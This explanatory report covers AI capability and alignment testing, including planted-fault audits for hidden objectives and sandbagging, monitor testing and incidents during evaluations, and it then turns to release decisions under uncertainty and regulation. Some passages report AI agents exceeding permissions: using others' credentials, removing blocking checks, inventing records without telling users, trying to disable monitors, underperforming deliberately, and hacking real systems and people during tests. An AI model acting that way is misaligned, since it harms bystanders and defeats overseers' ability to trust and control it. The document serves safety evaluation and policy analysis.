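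#### What the official guidance covers

The network based its document partly on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. The document takes three principles from that draft: evaluators should make scores comparable, make test conditions resemble real use, and control costs.

Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simple, but the prompt may suit one model and hide another's ability. The network says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do. That would support publishing both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, each clearly labelled with the harness used.

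In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. It makes an exception for sensitive details, such as dangerous test questions and successful jailbreaks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They could then avoid running tests that wouldn't affect the decision.

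The network's document mainly covers how to run existing, automatically graded capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. A developer could follow all of its advice and still wrongly conclude from a sound score that a model was safe.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AISI in October 2026, addresses risks that tests before release can miss. The institute thinks risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. It wants to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. The guidance may help careful developers, but others can ignore it until a law or a customer requires them to follow it.

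### Testing the tests

Evaluators can plant a known fault in a model and check whether a test finds it. However, Kaur noted that laboratories almost never report detection rates from such positive controls.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This supports giving outside evaluators more access, though four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

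Deliberate underperformance proved harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team try to identify the underperforming ones. The second team could not do so reliably. Evaluators therefore have to measure separately how well they can detect each kind of fault.

Evaluators also need many planted faults before they can rely on a test. Suppose a test finds 19 out of 20. The best estimate of its detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous if the detection rate is 95%, but a 3% chance if it is 75%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, evaluators would need to plant 59 independent faults, and the test would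 have to find them all.

Training 59 faulty models would be expensive. Testing the systems that monitor for misbehaviour costs less, because developers can replay the same records many times. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI work from October 2026 that tested monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

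The biggest weakness of planted faults is that researchers can plant only those they can imagine and produce, so a test that finds all of them may still miss a fault that arises naturally during training.

#### Searching for unknown faults

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the "auditor agents" that the company uses to look for failures its fixed tests don't cover. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

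When an audit reveals a gap in OpenAI's tests, the company confirms the finding and builds a fixed test from it. Developers can then check whether later models have the same fault. But if they also train models to pass that test, a better score may show only that the models have learned to handle those particular situations.

An auditor that finds a fault has shown that the fault exists. If it finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret unless the developer knows how often the auditor finds faults planted to test it.

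#### Comparing predictions with real use

Even a test that finds every planted fault might not predict how often a model will misbehave after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

Developers could record a numerical prediction before release and compare it with what happens afterward. Suppose tests suggest that an agent will exceed its permissions in one session out of 10,000. Monitors should find about 100 cases in the first million sessions. If they find 300 genuine cases, the test underestimated the rate by a factor of at least three, since the monitors may have missed some. The developer would have good reason to distrust the same test for its next model.

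Such comparisons directly address the gap between tests and use, but they have limits. OpenAI points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't learn what the model would have done next. Findings from use by a developer's own researchers may not apply to customers. Waiting for a failure to happen is also not an acceptable way to check a prediction if that failure could be catastrophic.

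Testing whole systems could narrow the gap before release. Singapore's institute advises testing a model together with the rest of the product in realistic conditions, according to AISI's summary. But the extra realism makes results less stable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that every step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. Evaluators would therefore need more runs to get an equally precise result.

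### When testing does harm

A realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted the breach, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the UK institute itself. During a test of hacking skill, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

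Anthropic also changed its procedures after incidents. Ryan reports that it temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, and introduced live monitoring for web-search tests that needed that access. Tests can be more dangerous when evaluators switch off a model's standard safeguards, as Anthropic sometimes does to measure the model's underlying behaviour.

Cutting off a model's internet access during a test protects bystanders but can make the model look less capable than it is. An agent that can't look up a method or download a tool may fail at an attack it could carry out after release. Evaluators can build a private imitation of the internet, but a crude one may limit the agent's performance or let the agent detect that it is being tested. Evaluators who have to use a more restricted test should leave a larger safety margin when they interpret a low score.

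ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, and confirm that they have contained the problem before agents resume work. These practices can limit the damage from a test, but they don't make its score more accurate.

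Better tests also take more time and money. If a developer turns 500 single prompts into five-message conversations and runs each conversation ten times, it needs 25,000 responses instead of 500. Checking the grader and reading transcripts add more work. The French institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper if the results give a reason to. This makes sense when a light test is likely to reveal the problem, but it could miss an ability that appears only after a lot of elicitation.

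The network leaves open which safeguards evaluators should keep when they can't use them all. Anthropic would start with a clear definition, a grader checked against people and an estimate of uncertainty. These are sensible minimums for almost any test, but a developer could meet all three and still miss sandbagging or poor elicitation. If a release depends on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer should also use strong elicitation and planted faults, because an error in testing that claim could make a dangerous model look safe.

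## What should decision-makers do when the tests are inconclusive?

A developer can test a model carefully and still not know whether it is dangerous. The developer still has to decide whether to release it, because releasing the model and holding it back both have drawbacks. A regulator that waits for better evidence is also making a decision, since companies can keep releasing models under the existing rules.

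### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and M the cost of missing a real danger. Without safeguards, the expected loss is pM. With safeguards, it is (1 − p)F. The safeguards are therefore worth adding when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If M is fifty times F, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A regulator who accepted that ratio should require safeguards even for a model that was 97% likely to be harmless.

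In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that passed the test had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous if the test caught 95% of dangerous models, and a 4.7% chance if it caught only 60%. The 2% line falls between these figures. At 0.6%, the expected loss is 0.3F without safeguards and 0.99F with them, so the developer should not add them. At 4.7%, the expected loss is 2.4F without safeguards and 0.95F with them, so it should. A developer that believed its test caught 95% of dangerous models when it caught only 60% would wrongly leave the safeguards out.

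With other costs, the same error might not matter:

| Cost of missing a danger | Line | Decision at 0.6% | Decision at 4.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times F | 9.1% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 50 times F | 2.0% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 1,000 times F | 0.1% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The error reverses the decision only if M is between about 20 and 162 times F. Decision-makers who are sure that M is thousands of times F don't need to settle how good the test is, because the model needs safeguards either way.

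### What the rule leaves out

People may disagree far more about how much harm each mistake would do than about the test. Nobody can confidently estimate how many people a biological attack would kill. The two mistakes also harm different people. Needless safeguards reduce the developer's sales and block some researchers' legitimate questions, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If a developer expected to bear only a tenth of M, it would act as if M were five times F, and its line would rise from 2% to 17%. It would then be in the developer's interest to release a model with a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the line.

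The rule also depends on the safeguards working. If they would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold for adding them would rise from 2% to 7.4%, and they would no longer be worth adding at 4.7%. The developer would then have to find better safeguards or consider not releasing the model.

Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A developer can remove needless filters, but it can't take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours starting with safeguards and relaxing them later. But caution can also do permanent harm, for instance if a restriction delays a treatment and patients die.

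The rule ignores the value of waiting for better evidence. Suppose another study could establish for certain whether the model was dangerous. A developer that put the chance of danger at 0.6% would expect the study to save it at most 0.3F, the loss it expects without safeguards. If the correct chance was 4.7%, the study would be worth up to 0.95F. A developer that trusts its test too much will therefore also spend too little on checking it.

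Studies rarely give certainty, and their results can come too late. Anthropic (2026) writes that it supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Temporary safeguards can reduce the risk while decision-makers wait for results.

### Safeguards for an unproven danger

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Level 3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required better protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic built filters that check both requests and answers.

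Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them, calling this a "precautionary, provisional action". It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger those safeguards address. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic thought it could rule out the danger for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released with Level 2 safeguards.

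The company had also used the scores cautiously. It tested several versions of each model, including some without harmlessness training, and gave the decision-makers all the versions' scores. Relying on the best of several scores tends to overestimate a model, as it did on Chatbot Arena, but in a test of dangerous abilities, overestimation makes false reassurance less likely.

The decision looks sound under the rule. The possible harm was very large, and Anthropic later described the burden of Level 3 on its operations as reasonable. When it repeated its harmful biology prompts with the safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response. The burden on users is harder to judge. Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless requests in one set of tests, but Anthropic did not list a separate figure for the model with the new safeguards.

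The weakness of this approach is that "cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance. As tests saturate, developers will be able to rule out less, and the phrase will apply to almost every new model. A rough probability, even a range, would show how close the developer thought the model was to the threshold.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

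On 1 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before tightening its controls, its staff would have spent those weeks using a Critical-level model with weaker protection. But Anthropic was still uncertain about biological risk nine months after it released Opus 4, so a developer can't assume that it will resolve the uncertainty soon after taking a precaution.

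### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Stopping development costs much more than adding filters. If a pause costs 25 times as much as the safeguards in the example and the possible harm stays the same, M is only twice F, and the line rises from 2% to 33%. A developer that merely couldn't rule out a danger would have a much weaker case for pausing than for adding filters.

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy seemed to require a pause in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then replaced it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the new version no longer implies that Anthropic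 will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.

#### How much did the tests have to do with it?

Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems: its tests left a "zone of ambiguity" about whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find it very hard to meet the requirements at the higher levels. For example, RAND had concluded that nobody could currently achieve its highest standard of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

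Ambiguous test results mainly weakened the policy's influence on other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade them to act. But its models eventually passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and the same tests were not enough to show that it was high. It could respond internally by adding safeguards as a precaution, but it could hardly ask competitors to make large sacrifices on the same evidence.

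Others give more weight to competition. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's main justification was collective action. The company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, as Futurism reports. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, put more of the blame on the science. He told TIME that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

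Better tests would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Clear proof of danger might have persuaded governments to act, and Anthropic would then have lost less by pausing. But the highest security standard would still have been unachievable, and competitors could have ignored the proof.

The costs of a pause may also have affected how Anthropic read its tests. Williams and Freund report a second justification, that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly measures or stop. This incentive has little effect when a test result is clear, but when the result is ambiguous, honest people may settle on the interpretation that lets them continue.

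#### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic still promises to keep at least its Level 3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as protecting weights from state hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might weaken because of competitors, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

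The company also committed to publishing a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. These reports explain decisions to continue and cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. Outside review is compulsory only for "highly capable" models, which is a very demanding standard. Anthropic has also heavily redacted the report.

#### What critics answered

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he credits it for admitting this before it had to choose between a pause and a release. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

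Mowshowitz writes that many people had supported testing organisations such as METR because test results were supposed to trigger developers' commitments. He now expects even Anthropic to rely on its own judgement instead when a model passes such a test. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause.

Anthropic's Sam Bowman replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still included much more transparency that outsiders could verify. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they object that the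 company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

The value of the new policy depends on what happens when outsiders find a mistake in a Risk Report. Early on, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, which is the kind of scrutiny Anthropic wanted to invite. But the policy doesn't require the company to delay a model when a reviewer disagrees with it, so when the evidence is ambiguous, Anthropic's own leadership now makes the decision.

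### How much evidence should a law require?

Governments face the same uncertainty, but their rules apply to every company and are harder to change. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want strong evidence before governments act, and argues that this demand can be dangerous.

#### The case for waiting

Governor Gavin Newsom insisted on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of the risks meets a high standard.

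These demands are reasonable when a rule is expensive. If an attacker could use a search engine to find what a model offers, restricting the model would impose the cost F without avoiding M. The early studies of open models could not rule out this possibility.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. This is a serious objection to the decision rule, because if p could be 0.1% or 10%, a regulator can't use a 2% threshold to decide what to do.

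A government that does nothing gets the same outcome as one that has judged the probability of harm too low to justify acting. It may have good reasons, for instance that the costs of a rule are certain while its benefits are speculative. It should then be willing to say how high the probability would have to be to change its mind.

#### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is already biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure. For example, they can easily train a model not to insult a group of people but miss subtler biases in how it describes that group.

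A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite this record as one reason engineers neglected warnings. Nine flights without a failure are very weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Casper and colleagues also fear that companies will use calls for evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. They point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the article had not disclosed these ties. The article later included a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties justify examining an argument carefully but don't show that it is wrong.

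The tobacco comparison supports only part of their case. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for "reasonably positive evidence", researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths. The largest feared harms from AI are still predictions. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and their prediction led others to look for it. Waiting for proof would have meant letting some of the damage happen first.

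Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they work, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. The researchers accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which is cheaper and produces the missing evidence.

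The decision rule supports this. If a reporting duty cost a hundredth as much as the safeguards in the example and prevented a tenth of the harm by giving early warning, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The duty would then be worth having even if the chance of danger were only 0.6%.

Without such duties, companies also have a reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help someone sue the company. If a government refuses to act without evidence, the companies that record the least are the safest from regulation.

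The two sides disagree less about process rules than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting, evaluations and a registry, though according to Casper and colleagues, they gave regulators no particular role in these. It is harder to decide whether a government should impose an expensive restriction when the evidence for it is weak. Casper and colleagues' distinction doesn't settle this, because a duty to report can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

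### Rules that depend less on tests

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that a government could adopt without first proving a particular risk. In February 2025, they credited the European Union with nine of them in full and the United States with only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since adopted others, including incident reporting.

**Incident reporting** provides evidence from real use instead of tests, but only after something has gone wrong. It can also make companies that monitor their models closely look less safe. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and reports the nine it detects, while another has 30 and reports the six it detects. The second will look safer, although it has three times as many incidents. A regulator would have to check how well each company monitors its models before comparing their reports.

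**Security duties** make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a model, whether or not the developer has tested it properly. They don't prevent misuse by people with ordinary access, and they can't protect weights that a developer publishes. The strongest protection would be too expensive to require for every model, so a government has to decide which models need it, and may have to rely on tests to do so. Casper and colleagues propose a more modest rule, requiring developers to document their security measures in general terms.

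Compute thresholds, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, apply regardless of how a model scores on tests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they are only a rough guide to danger. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model's abilities two years later with a ninth of the compute and fall below the threshold. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, it would also cover more harmless models.

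How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If crossing it only requires registration, a mistake means unnecessary paperwork for the developer of a harmless model. If crossing it prevents a release, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds mainly for registration. They add that thresholds may be the only workable option for stricter rules until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

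Documentation can also give courts evidence to judge. Casper and colleagues suggest that a court could compare a company's records with those of its competitors, which would encourage each company to be at least as careful as the others. But no company would look negligent in this comparison if they all shared the same weakness, such as a poor test for sandbagging.

A law could combine these rules with tests. The amount of computing could determine which developers must secure their models and report incidents. A developer that wanted to remove a costly safeguard would need good test results to justify removing it. An inconclusive test would leave the safeguard in place. That would be sensible for filters, which are fairly cheap and easy to remove. Barnett and Thiergart would extend this principle to development itself, which would have to stop if developers couldn't justify their tests.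 A halt costs much more than a filter, so a government would need a higher probability of danger, or a much larger possible harm, to justify one.
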